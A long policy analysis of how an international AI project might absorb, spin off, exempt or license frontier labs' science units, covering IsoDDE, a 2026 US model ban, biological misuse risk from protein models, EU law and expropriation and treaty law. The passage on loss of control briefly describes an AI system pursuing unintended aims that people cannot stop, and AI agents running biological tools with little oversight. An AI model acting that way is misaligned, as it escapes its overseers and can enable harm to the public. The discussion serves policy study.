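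Engineers are also moving from general AI to science. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reports that Oriol Vinyals, a technical lead on Gemini, and other colleagues left with Jeff Dean for Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific experiments. An exemption for people who had worked mainly on science would exclude Vinyals.

### Specialised models are still improving

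The best evidence on the other side is IsoDDE, which Isomorphic described less than two years after it and DeepMind released AlphaFold 3. IsoDDE leads on the hardest small-molecule cases and also made big gains on antibodies, whose most variable loop is very hard to predict. In Isomorphic's test on 334 antibody-target pairs unlike the training examples, IsoDDE made highly accurate predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2. Buntz puts its accuracy on another set of antibody problems at roughly 76%, compared with 48% for AlphaFold 3.

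Isomorphic also says IsoDDE can beat physics-based simulations at predicting how tightly a drug binds. Those simulations take much longer and, unlike IsoDDE, need a structure from a laboratory experiment to start from.

These are the company's own results, and outsiders can't run the model to check them. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who is developing open versions of AlphaFold, still considered the model a major advance, comparable to an "AlphaFold4", but said nobody outside the company knew the details (Scientific American, *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*).

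The secrecy makes it hard to be certain that Gemini had no role. Jaderberg credits the result to computing power, data and algorithms. Diego del Alamo of Takeda, a drug company, wondered how much of it was due to private data from industry partners. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data was essential, because his own team is still finding improvements with public data. None of these explanations involves a general-purpose model. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs described IsoDDE as a set of "foundational AI models", a term so vague that an inspector would have to ask what each model was trained on.

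IsoDDE may depend more on Google's computers than on Gemini. Isomorphic reports its antibody results at increasing amounts of computing per prediction, so even the finished engine might need many chips to perform at its best. Biohub's ESMFold2 is another sign that specialised models can advance without a frontier lab, and outsiders can download it, unlike IsoDDE.

### Eighteen days in June

A unit that does need a general-purpose model can lose access to it within a day. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred everyone who wasn't a US national from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The export control directive applied even to foreign employees of American companies. Anthropic suspended both models for all users, including Americans, the next day, presumably because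 it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a select group of large American companies and agencies. It withdrew the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide the next day. The European Union had meanwhile been offered Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but lost it within days.

The order addressed concerns about hacking, and the foreign users Chatham House mentions are cyber defenders rather than scientists. But a similar order covering Gemini would shut British scientists in London out of a model their own employer built. Spinning off the unit, exempting it or moving the scientists to California wouldn't prevent this, because the rule depended on the user's nationality.

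A ten-year drug programme can survive eighteen days without a general-purpose model. But on 13 June, nobody outside the American government could know that the ban would be short. A manager who had to plan for six months without the model might well have cancelled experiments or bought a worse substitute. Scientists who had AlphaFold 3's weights on their own machines would not have faced that decision.

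An international project might supply the model more reliably, since its members would have signed a treaty. But under Forethought's voting rules, the US government could do to a member country what it did to the European Union in June, unless the treaty classified access to the model as a major decision.

### Renting the project's model

One remedy is supervised access, in which approved scientists send questions to the project's model without receiving its weights. The project's staff could log the requests, limit how many each unit made, and close the account of anyone who started doing AI research. Customers of Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve service already use Gemini's ideas without having its weights.

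AlphaEvolve would suit this arrangement quite well. The science unit could run the evaluator on its own computers, receive programs from the project's model and send back only the scores, keeping its raw data in-house. For a tool like the AI co-scientist, the unit would have to reveal much more, because the model can't criticise a hypothesis about a disease without seeing it. Isomorphic's partners might not want a body owned by a dozen governments to keep a record of their best ideas.

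Supervised access would also let the project control what science gets done with the model. It could make a unit wait when it needed the chips for its own training. It could replace the model with a new version during a study, so that nobody could repeat the earlier results. A unit that wanted a version trained on its own data, as OpenAI might for a successor to GPT-Rosalind, would have to ask the project to make one. MAGIC's isolated site might not allow any outside connection.

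The project could also withdraw a science unit's access to the model suddenly. A treaty could require ninety days' notice, but governments would insist on an exception for emergencies, and they would probably have called June 2026 an emergency. A better protection would be to let each unit keep an older general-purpose model on its own monitored computers, under a licence to run it but not train it further. The older model would be worse, but the scientists could carry on working. Governments would have to judge it safe enough to leave outside the project, and a unit that relied on it for long would end up with the same outdated tools as someone using today's open-weight models.

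A trial separation, like the one Britain held with DERA, could measure how much a science unit depends on its general-purpose model. Google could switch off Gemini for its science teams for a month, including the coding assistants, and record which projects stopped, slowed down or carried on as before. Some work would be lost, and Alphabet would have an incentive to exaggerate the damage if it wanted to keep the teams, so independent scientists should design the trial.

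## Whether scientific models are dangerous in themselves

A rule about general AI is most likely to miss the specialised models that need Gemini least. Even if an international project controlled every frontier model, a company, university or charity might still be free to publish a protein model that helps someone make a toxin. Planners therefore also have to ask who would deal with that danger under each option.

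### Losing control and helping an attacker

Supporters of a monopoly mainly fear losing control of a general system that would pursue aims its developers didn't intend and that people couldn't stop. Such a system would have to make plans and act on them in many different settings. A model can contribute to biological misuse without these abilities or any aims of its own, because a person supplies the intention and the plan and uses the model for one piece of technical help.

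A narrow model can still be hazardous, because much of what scientists need to know to defend against a disease would also help someone make it worse. Biohub's *ESM3* reports that BioNTech, a vaccine maker, and InstaDeep, an AI company, adapted an earlier ESM model to the Covid virus, and that it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. Health officials want this information as early as possible, and an attacker might want it too.

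Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, distinguishes two ways AI could increase the danger of biological attacks. Chatbots could let more people attempt an attack by explaining things that only experts used to know. Biological models could make the worst possible attack deadlier, even if no more people could attempt one. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* makes a similar distinction and warns that policies designed for chatbots may do little about the second danger. An international project would take responsibility for the first danger along with the general-purpose models, while the second would stay with the science units, wherever they ended up.

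Misuse and loss of control could occur together when an AI agent operates a biological tool. Most such tools are hard to use, because the user has to pick the right one, prepare its inputs and interpret the results. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use protein design tools, concludes that the leading models can lower these barriers by finding the information and running the tools themselves. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier labs' industry body, adds that future agents might carry out parts of such work with little human involvement, which would make harmful activity harder to notice or interrupt. Google DeepMind has also raised concerns about pairing Gemini with specialised biology models, according to AI News (2026).

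A monopoly would help with this combined risk, since the project could forbid its own agents to operate the riskiest tools. But it couldn't control the general-purpose models that anyone can already download, or stop a trained biologist who can use the tools without an agent.

### Seven steps to an attack

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) assessed how much ESM3, a protein model, could help an attacker. They used a "biorisk chain" of seven steps, from the intention to attack to the release of a pathogen or toxin. They judged whether access to ESM3 would plausibly make each step easier, rating this as likely, a realistic possibility or unlikely on a scale that British intelligence analysts use. They concluded that four steps could become easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it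 into a weapon.

Qureshi and colleagues based these ratings on the model's documentation, without measuring anything, and acknowledge that they are subjective. They also concede that the chain combines getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step, although these remain significant obstacles. They focused on the open version of ESM3 because an attacker could run it privately, but they did not account for the developers' removal of virus data from that version.

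Researchers also disagree about how much it matters if four of the seven steps become easier. Qureshi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Peppin and others, who think that today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues contrast this view with a 2020 calculation by Sandberg and Nelson, which treats an attack as a series of steps. An attacker has to complete every step, so making several of them easier raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

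Invented numbers can illustrate the disagreement. If an attacker had an even chance at each of seven independent steps, the attempt would succeed about once in 128 tries. If a model raised the chance to three in four on four of those steps, the attempt would succeed about once in 25 tries, a fivefold increase. But suppose one of the other three steps, such as getting the materials, succeeded only once in a thousand tries. The model's help would still multiply the risk by five, but even with that help the attempt would succeed only about once in 13,000 tries. Whether ESM3 is dangerous therefore depends heavily on obstacles that have nothing to do with ESM3, and the case study doesn't measure them.

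### What the developers left out of ESM3

As a precaution, EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses from the training set before it released the open version, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. The filter took out 10.6 million sequences, well under 1% of the total. The developers also deleted 14% of the keywords that a user could type to describe what a protein should do, because those keywords related to viruses or toxins.

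They then compared the open model with one of the same size that was trained on all the data. One test measured how well each model could rank the effects of mutations that laboratories had already measured, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a useless one. On 28 datasets about viral proteins, the open model averaged 0.17, compared with 0.28 for the other model. A simple table of which amino acids tend to replace each other does as well as the open model did. On 189 datasets about other proteins, the two models were almost equal, at 0.45 and 0.46. The open model was also slightly worse at predicting the shapes of viral proteins, with an accuracy score of 0.56 compared with 0.60.

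The precaution therefore did almost no harm to ordinary protein science. It did hinder virologists, because it removed an ability that vaccine researchers could use as well as attackers. However, the full model was not very good at viruses in the first place. The scores are little evidence of how dangerous either model is, because the developers ran these tests themselves and ranking single mutations is very different from designing a weapon. Outside scientists who reviewed the release unanimously told the company that the benefits greatly outweighed any risk.

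*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper for an American consortium of biological engineers, argues that leaving data out of training works only if the developer also controls access to the finished model. The developers of Evo, a model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect animals and plants, but soon after they published it, other researchers trained it further on viruses of that kind. Rivera would therefore filter data where doing so helps, but not rely on filtering as the main defence.

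### Whether Europe's rules cover biological models

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must assess and reduce dangers that include help with biological weapons. But only general-purpose models can fall into this category, and the Act doesn't specify whether being good at many tasks within biology makes a model general-purpose.

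Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that this excludes ESM3, since it doesn't work with human language. The Commission justifies the test by what a model can do with language, such as communicate and reason, and it lists models trained to simulate the weather or physical systems among those that don't qualify. Yet an annex to the Act includes biological sequences among the things the Commission may consider when deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk. Lawmakers apparently expected to regulate models like ESM3, but this procedure may never apply to them if they don't count as general-purpose.

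Hopkins thinks the Commission's AI Office could fix this without changing the law. She first suggests reading "language" to include the language of proteins, since the guidelines don't require it to be human. Her second suggestion relies on a paragraph that lets a model count as general-purpose "exceptionally" if it is general enough, even if it fails the usual test. ESM3 handles a protein's sequence, shape and function, and other programs can build on its output.

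The second suggestion is better. Comparing a protein sequence to a language is useful in biology, but the comparison fits poorly with the guidelines' reasons for asking about language. Neither reading is settled, because the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest ESM3 took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but the developers give that figure for the largest one. Their figures for models the size of the open version go no higher than 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a fortieth of the Commission's threshold. If the AI Office decided that proteins are a language, the rules would cover the largest ESM3, which users could reach only through the company's servers and safety filters. They would not cover the version that anyone can download unless the AI Office used the exceptional route.

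Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to designate ESM3 as a systemic risk under its existing powers and then revise the guidelines. Amending the Act so that a model could be a systemic risk without being general-purpose would be more robust but slow. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export control list. A treaty for an international project would have the same gap if it borrowed Europe's definition of general-purpose AI.

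### What still stands in an attacker's way

A protein design is only a file until someone makes the protein, and many designs don't work. ESM3's developers tested 96 of its designs for a new fluorescent protein. The most interesting one was unlike anything in nature, but it was 50 times dimmer than natural versions and took a week to start glowing. They used that result to generate another 96 designs with the model, tested those, and found several that were about as bright as natural ones. They did this in a professional laboratory, and fluorescence is easier to check than most properties.

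The same experiment should worry the sceptics a little. The model removed most of the searching, since it took fewer than 200 tests to find a working protein among more possibilities than there are atoms in the visible universe. Protein designers at a workshop in January 2025 argued that a design isn't a hazard until someone makes it. Rivera accepts this but expects better models to need less testing, and would rather catch a threat at the design stage.

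Most laboratories also order their DNA from companies instead of making it, and many of these companies check the customer and compare the order with sequences known to be dangerous. Rivera calls this a critical checkpoint and wants the screening tools updated to catch dangerous designs that resemble no known threat. The Frontier Model Forum reports that, in recent tests, improved tools could detect some sequences that AI had altered. But campaigners were still asking for compulsory screening in June 2026, so an attacker may find a supplier that doesn't check.

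The wider surveys suggest that a minority of tools deserve most of the concern. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes an index that the American research organisation made with a British think tank. Of 57 leading biological tools, it rated 13 "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case review. The remaining 29 fell into neither group. Several of the red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade immunity, and eight of the 13 are fully open.

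RAND's Steph Guerra says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about the tools of drug companies, which already restrict access. If she is right, Isomorphic's secret models are less worrying than their quality suggests, and a treaty that focused on the frontier labs' science units would miss much of the risk.

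### Who would guard the models

Absorption would allow the tightest control over who used a dangerous model. The project's testers could also try the model together with the project's agents, because the combination may be dangerous even if neither looks very dangerous alone.

But absorption would gather the best dual-use biology in one place, under a secretive body that also had the world's most capable general AI. Countries outside the project would have to trust its claim that it was working only on medicine and defence. Absorption would also do nothing about the tools that worry Guerra most. By Rivera's figures, RFdiffusion, a university model that designs new proteins, used less than 1/600 as much compute as AlphaFold 3, so academic groups would keep building such tools whatever happened to DeepMind.

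An international staff would also run into American export law. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that sharing certain biological information with a foreign colleague counts as an export, even if both are in the same office in San Francisco. Test results that show how a model could help with a weapon may well fall under this rule. All nine of Forethought's founding members belong to the Australia Group, whose members cooperate against chemical and biological proliferation, and the Commerce Department often requires no licence for them. The State Department's rules on military biology are stricter and make no exception even for Britain, Canada or Australia. A first permit can take a month or more, but it can cover named people for several years, so a project with enough warning could get one before it opened.

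A spin-off raises the opposite worry, that nobody would guard the models closely enough. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (July 2026) sets out a joint effort by the two Alphabet companies to prevent misuse and prepare for outbreaks. They have built more than 15 partnerships with governments, scientists and biosecurity groups, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. If Alphabet had to sell Isomorphic, the new owner would have to rebuild its half of this effort or pay DeepMind for help.

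The new owner might also publish the weights, as Biohub did, and nobody can recall them afterwards. A drug company would probably keep them secret, so governments would have to keep the closest watch on the buyers that would do the most for open science. Outside tests before any release might stop a harmful model, though they would delay harmless ones by some weeks.

An exemption would leave the risk to national biosecurity rules, as it is today. The lab would keep its safety staff, which is an advantage over a sale, but the rules are patchy. In 2023 an American executive order required developers to report on biological models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, but the Trump administration has since rescinded it. Europe's rules may not apply, and RAND calls oversight fragmented across countries and institutions. The project wouldn't have created these gaps, but governments might take "exempt"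 to mean "safe" and feel less need to fill them.

### A separate biological licence

Governments could instead leave a science unit outside the project and license it separately for biological risk. The project's inspectors would check whether the unit was secretly building general AI, while a biosecurity regulator would judge whether a particular model was too dangerous to release, or to train at all. None of the plans for an international project includes this arrangement, but proposals for regulating biology already contain most of its parts.

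The regulator would need to decide which models require a licence. Compute is a poor guide, as RFdiffusion shows, so Rivera wants governments to list the abilities that would cause concern and develop ways to test for them. A report from the American National Academies gives examples, such as reliably producing the genome of a working virus. A model with none of the listed abilities might only have to register. A model with any of them would need outside testing and secure storage, and its developer could offer it only to approved users.

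All of Us, an American health research programme, already has a working system for approving users. It holds volunteers' genomes and medical records and sorts its data into public, registered and controlled tiers. To use the upper two, a scientist must take training and pass an exam, and their institution must sign a contract accepting responsibility. The scientist can then start new projects without applying again. A virologist could use a restricted protein model on similar terms. The university that built the model might not be able to afford the servers, so Rivera suggests that the American national laboratories host high-risk models for such groups.

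At present, developers mostly assess the risks of their own models. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model trained on viruses, rates the model as a low biosecurity risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect people. That rating may well be correct, but the developers made it themselves. RAND is building an observatory that would track new tools continuously and give governments early warnings. A regulator could use it to choose which models to examine.

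Rivera would object to licensing most tools now. He thinks restricted access is out of proportion to the risk from current models, because nobody has agreed on what the threats are. Restricting access can also hinder research. When DeepMind first described AlphaFold 3 without releasing its code, a group of researchers complained in an open letter that even the journal's reviewers hadn't been able to examine the code, and that others would waste time rebuilding it. This is a strong argument against licensing every protein model, but a weaker one against licensing a dozen or so of the riskiest, especially if reviewers are among the approved users.

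Licensing is harder to defend on enforcement. A small team can train a hazardous biological model on far fewer chips than the project's inspectors would be looking for, and regulators can't recall the open models that people already have. Companies and universities would probably comply, because they need funding, customers and journals. Someone who intended harm would not apply for a licence, so governments would still need DNA screening to stop them. Countries might also compete to offer the easiest licence, so the project's members would have to agree on common tests, even if each ran its own regulator.

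The regulator would also depend on the project for access to its best model, which testers would need to find out what a capable agent can do with a biological tool. The treaty would have to guarantee that access. In return, governments would get a rule that covered Biohub and the universities as well as Alphabet, and that continued to apply to a model when its owner changed. Whoever bought Isomorphic would have to satisfy the same regulator before publishing anything.

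## What the law would require

Absorbing a science unit would take it from its owner, whereas a licence only controls what the owner may do with a protein model. Lawyers call it expropriation when a state takes private property, and most legal systems allow it only by law and with compensation. An international project would have no territory or legislature, so its member governments would have to take the property under their own laws and then hand it to the project. For Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, those governments would mainly be the United States and Britain.

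Alphabet could also agree to sell. Even then, the price would depend on what it expected to get if it refused, so governments would need to know their legal powers before opening talks.

### Taking a unit in the United States

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the federal government take private property for public use if it pays "just compensation". Courts usually set this at market value, what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. They measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so the project's need for a protein model wouldn't raise its price. They also tend to ignore changes in value caused by the government's own plans. Congress might therefore save little by banning Alphabet from training large models and then taking its idle laboratories a year later.

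In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that a company's trade secrets, in that case test data on pesticides, can also be property protected by the Fifth Amendment. A company that keeps its model weights secret could probably make the same claim.

A president would need a statute to hand Google's science teams to an international project, much as Congress passed one in 1946 to create the atomic monopoly. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Two months later, in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer, the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him that power. Congress had considered a similar power in 1947 and decided against it. A treaty wouldn't remove the government's duty to pay for what it takes, because treaties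 rank below the Constitution in American law.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 may already give the president some of the powers he would need. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) discusses the Act in relation to a project run by the US government alone. The president can use the Act to make companies accept contracts that promote national defence, and to control the distribution of materials and services essential to it. If the project took all the computing power needed for frontier training, nobody else could train a frontier model, though shareholders would still own the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to allow this, but notes that its feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

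The Act's history supports the doubters. The Act originally included a power to requisition property, which Congress let lapse in 1953. The remaining powers concern orders and supplies, and it would be odd if a president could use them to get the same result after Congress let the direct power lapse. It is also unclear whether supplying a laboratory owned by a dozen governments would count as American national defence.

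A science unit could still suffer badly from a lawful order. If the government diverted a year's supply of chips to the project, a drug company waiting for some of them would probably get no compensation. In Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States (1923), a firm had a contract to buy steel plate at a good price, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output during the First World War. The Supreme Court refused the firm compensation because the government had frustrated its contract without taking it.

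### Taking a British company

DeepMind's main British company and Isomorphic are based in London, and a British minister would need an Act of Parliament to take either. Courts would read the Act as requiring compensation unless it clearly ruled this out. Britain has also accepted Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a state to take property only in the public interest and under conditions laid down by law.

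The Article doesn't mention compensation. The leading judgment on how much a state must pay when it nationalises a whole industry is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Lithgow and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1986), which concerned British aircraft makers and shipbuilders. The Labour Party promised to nationalise them in February 1974. The government's first bill ran out of time, the two Houses of Parliament couldn't agree on the second, and the third became law in March 1977 under a procedure that didn't need the House of Lords' consent. By then the list of companies to be nationalised had shrunk from 43 to 31.

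The government paid for shares at their average value between September 1973 and February 1974, before the election that made nationalisation likely. Few of the companies were listed on the stock exchange, so officials had to estimate what the other companies' shares would have sold for if they had been listed. They added nothing for control, although a buyer of a whole company normally pays more per share than someone buying a few shares. The former owners said this premium averaged 34% in takeovers in the first half of 1977. Retail prices had also nearly doubled between the start of the valuation period and the first nationalisations.

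The Conservatives thought the terms "grossly unfair" to some of the companies, but they kept the terms after winning power in 1979 because many people had already bought and sold shares based on them. The Court found no violation. A state must normally pay an amount "reasonably related" to the property's value, but it may pay less than full market value when the taking serves a legitimate public purpose, such as economic reform. The Court would accept Parliament's judgment on compensation unless it was "manifestly without reasonable foundation".

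This gives a British government wide discretion. An Act to nationalise DeepMind could value the company at a date before anyone took the international project seriously, and the state would keep any later growth in value. The state would also bear any fall in value, which was one reason the Court thought the shipbuilding formula fair.

Parliament can also work much faster than it did in the 1970s. In February 2008 it took no more than three days to pass the Act used to nationalise the bank Northern Rock. The valuer had to assume that the bank was receiving no government support, and concluded that the shares were worth nothing. The Strasbourg court rejected the shareholders' complaint in 2012. An Act for DeepMind could require the valuer to assume that the company was no longer allowed to train frontier models. This would be harder to defend, because Northern Rock had needed rescuing, while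 DeepMind would be losing a successful business because governments had banned it.

Alphabet has one advantage over the shipbuilders because it is foreign. Article 1 also refers to "the general principles of international law", which the European Court of Human Rights held protect only foreigners. It reasoned that foreigners usually have no vote on the laws that affect them, and that a state may ask its own nationals to bear more of the cost. International law traditionally requires "prompt, adequate and effective" compensation, although states have long disagreed about how much that is. A low payment to Alphabet would therefore be riskier for Britain than a low payment to a British owner.

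DeepMind would be difficult to value because Alphabet owns all of it and it has earned most of its income by doing research for other parts of the group. A valuer would have to estimate what an independent DeepMind would have sold, and to whom. Some of its inventions may belong to Google in California, where a British Act would have no force. The British and American governments would therefore have to pass matching laws and agree in advance which assets each would take.

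### Isomorphic's shareholders

Isomorphic is the hardest unit to take, because it has many foreign owners and no public price. It has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investors | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outside round | March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV |
| Series B | May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund |
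| Series C | November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital | Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet and all the earlier investors |

GV and CapitalG are Alphabet's own investment arms. MGX is a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, and Temasek belongs to the government of Singapore. According to Isomorphic Labs (2026), MGX, Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund all joined in the second round and invested again in the third. If Britain took the company, it would be taking property from state-backed investors in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore, neither of which is among the project's proposed founders. Britain would also have to pay its own fund, though that would only move public money from one account to another.

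MGX has good treaty protection. The UK Government's *Agreement for the Promotion and Protection of Investments* (1994), which Britain and the United Arab Emirates signed in 1992, covers shares and sets no minimum holding. Its definition of an investor includes development funds and the governments of the individual emirates. It also covers assets that an investor controls but does not own, so MGX should be able to claim even if it bought the shares through a subsidiary. If Britain took Isomorphic's assets and left the shareholders with an empty company, Britain would still owe compensation to the Emirati shareholders.

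Under the treaty with the Emirates, compensation must equal the investment's "genuine value" just before the taking happened or became public, whichever came first. Britain would have to pay without delay, in a form that MGX could move abroad, with interest at a commercial rate. The shipbuilding compensation would probably not have met this standard. The former owners of Brooke Marine, a small yard, received their last and largest payment in December 1980, more than three years after losing it. A similar Act might therefore treat Isomorphic's British shareholders lawfully but still break the treaty.

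The treaty also requires expropriation to serve a public purpose related to Britain's "internal needs". Britain could say that its citizens need protection from dangerous AI. MGX could answer that giving a drug company to an international body meets the needs of the project's members generally, and that nobody had shown Isomorphic to be dangerous. If three months of talks failed, the dispute would go to arbitration under the rules of a World Bank centre. If MGX won on this point, the expropriation would be unlawful however much Britain had paid, and arbitrators can award more for an unlawful expropriation than for a lawful one. In ADC v. Hungary (2006), the tribunal ordered Hungary to pay for the increase in an airport investment's value after the state had taken it.

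Cancelling the treaty first wouldn't free Britain from its obligations, because termination takes a year and existing investments would stay protected for another 20 years. The trade agreement that Britain has negotiated with six Gulf states has its own chapter on investment protection but leaves the treaty with the Emirates in place, according to White & Case's *Gulf co-operation council and the United Kingdom conclude FTA negotiations*. That agreement had been concluded but was not yet in force when the government published its summary, *UK-Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) trade deal*.

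Temasek's position is less certain. Britain's treaty with Singapore, whose text is in the World Trade Institute's *Singapore* (1975), also covers shareholdings of any size and requires compensation at market value. But it applies only to investments that the host government has "specifically approved in writing", and neither the company nor the British government has published such an approval for Temasek's stake. Temasek couldn't use the treaty's equal-treatment clause to claim the same protection as MGX, because the approval rule applies to every clause. In Gruslin v. Malaysia (2000), the tribunal enforced a similar condition, rejecting an investor's claim because he had bought shares on the stock exchange rather than investing in a project the government had approved.

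Singapore and Britain opened talks on a new investment treaty in March 2023, according to IFC Review's *UK* (2023). If the new treaty drops the approval rule, Temasek's protection could become similar to MGX's.

Alphabet and the American venture firms have no such treaty to rely on, because Britain and the United States have never signed one. They would have to use the Convention or ask the US government to press their case. The government might not want to press hard, because the United States would be the project's largest member under Forethought's plan.

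All these claims would be against Britain, even if the other members had asked it to take Isomorphic and would share the results. The agreement setting up the project should therefore specify how its members would divide the bill.

### What Isomorphic might cost

Isomorphic hasn't disclosed its valuation or the size of anyone's stake, so outsiders can't say what a fair price would be. Purely as an illustration, if the $5 billion bought 10% of the company, the whole company would be worth $50 billion, and if it bought 20%, $25 billion. A government that also paid the 34% control premium claimed in Lithgow would owe about $67 billion in the first case and $33.5 billion in the second. On the same assumptions, an investor with 2% would be owed between $500 million and $1 billion before any premium.

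These sums probably overstate what the owners would lose. A company's value after a funding round includes the new money, and the government would get whatever Isomorphic hadn't spent. Venture investors also often receive shares with special rights, such as getting their money back first if the company does badly. The older shares are then worth less than the newest ones, so multiplying the newest share price by the total number of shares overstates the company's value.

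The valuation date could matter more than the method. Under the shipbuilding Act, owners of unlisted shares issued after the valuation period generally got back what they had paid. If an Act for Isomorphic copied this rule and used a period before November 2026, the Series C investors would recover their $5 billion, while Alphabet and the early investors would be paid at the older and presumably lower value. MGX could object to receiving the older value for the shares it bought in May, since its treaty requires paying their genuine value just before the taking became public.

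A high price would make absorbing Isomorphic less attractive, because the project would get much of the same science by hiring the company for a few years. A government might pay $25 billion for a frontier lab it considered dangerous, but it would find it much harder to explain spending that much on a company whose drugs hadn't yet reached clinical trials.

### Using patents without taking the company

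Governments could use a science unit's patented inventions without buying the unit. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, a patent owner can't stop the American government from using an invention, but can sue it for "reasonable and entire compensation". The same applies when a contractor uses an invention for the government with its consent. A laboratory that the project ran in Tennessee might count as such a contractor if the US government had hired it. An international body acting in its own name might not, because the law covers only use by or for the United States and excludes claims that arise abroad.

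Britain has a similar power called Crown use. Under the Patents Act 1977, a government department can give anyone written permission to use a patented invention "for the services of the Crown", but it must pay the owner. In 1965 the House of Lords allowed the health ministry to use the power to buy a cheaper version of an antibiotic for National Health Service hospitals. Parliament has extended the meaning of Crown services to cover some atomic energy research, and it could do the same for an AI project.

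Neither government's patent power would give the project everything it needed, though. A patent describes an invention publicly, but much of Isomorphic's value lies in model weights, training data and experience that it keeps secret, and the patent power would not oblige it to hand these over. The power would be more useful for a finished medicine, because a government could have someone else manufacture a drug that Isomorphic had designed.

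### Staff who don't want to move

None of the governments involved could force the labs' scientists to work for the international project. In Nokes v. Doncaster Amalgamated Collieries (1940), the House of Lords held that a court couldn't transfer a miner's contract to a new employer without his consent. Lord Atkin thought that the right to choose one's employer was the main difference between a servant and a serf.

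Under Britain's Transfer of Undertakings (Protection of Employment) Regulations 2006, known as TUPE, staff assigned to a business that changes hands automatically move to the new owner with their existing pay and terms. An employee can refuse to move, but the job then ends, usually without redundancy pay. If the move would make working conditions substantially worse, however, the employee can leave and claim to have been dismissed. A scientist who had to accept MAGIC's background checks and "lifestyle monitoring" would have a good case.

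TUPE applies only when the employer changes. If the government took Isomorphic's shares, the staff would still work for the same company, though they could resign as usual. If the government took DeepMind's science teams out of Google, it would have to decide who was assigned to them, and engineers who divided their time between protein research and Gemini could dispute the decision. The same problem would arise if Google sold the teams to a private buyer.

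British employment tribunals might be unable to hear claims against the project, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. Scientists would then lose a protection meant to cover their move to the project. The founding agreement could avoid this by creating a staff tribunal, which many international organisations have.

American law has no general equivalent of TUPE. The project would have to offer each scientist a job, and most could decline. It would also have trouble stopping them from working for a rival, at least in California, where state law voids most non-compete clauses. Congress could override that law, but doing so would restrict thousands of people who had never agreed to work for the project.

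### Ordering a sale

A spin-off would be cheaper for taxpayers than absorption, but a government would still need the legal power to order one. Competition authorities in Britain and the United States can get companies broken up, but only to protect competition, not because a protein team is too close to a dangerous AI lab.

Britain can also force sales under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. In December 2022 the government used it to make L1T FM Holdings sell Upp, a broadband company. L1T's ultimate owners included Russian nationals, and ministers feared that the Russian state could pressure those owners, according to Solicitors Journal's *L1T FM Holdings v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*. Virgin Media O2 bought the business. L1T kept the proceeds but argued that the price was too low because every bidder knew the government had ordered the sale.

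The Court of Appeal (2025) considered only whether the Convention entitled L1T to more money. It confirmed the rule from Lithgow that a state need not always pay full market value, and L1T got nothing extra. The 2021 Act creates no general right to compensation, though it lets ministers give financial help. Casemine's *No Automatic Right to Full Market-Value Compensation for NSIA Divestment Orders* summarises one argument in the case, that the Act regulates who may own a company and so differs from an ordinary nationalisation.

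Alphabet would probably have to accept a similar loss if a British law made it sell Isomorphic. Parliament would need to pass a new law to force the sale, because ministers can use the 2021 Act only for a limited time after someone acquires control of a company or an asset. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, long before the Act, and Alphabet set up Isomorphic itself.

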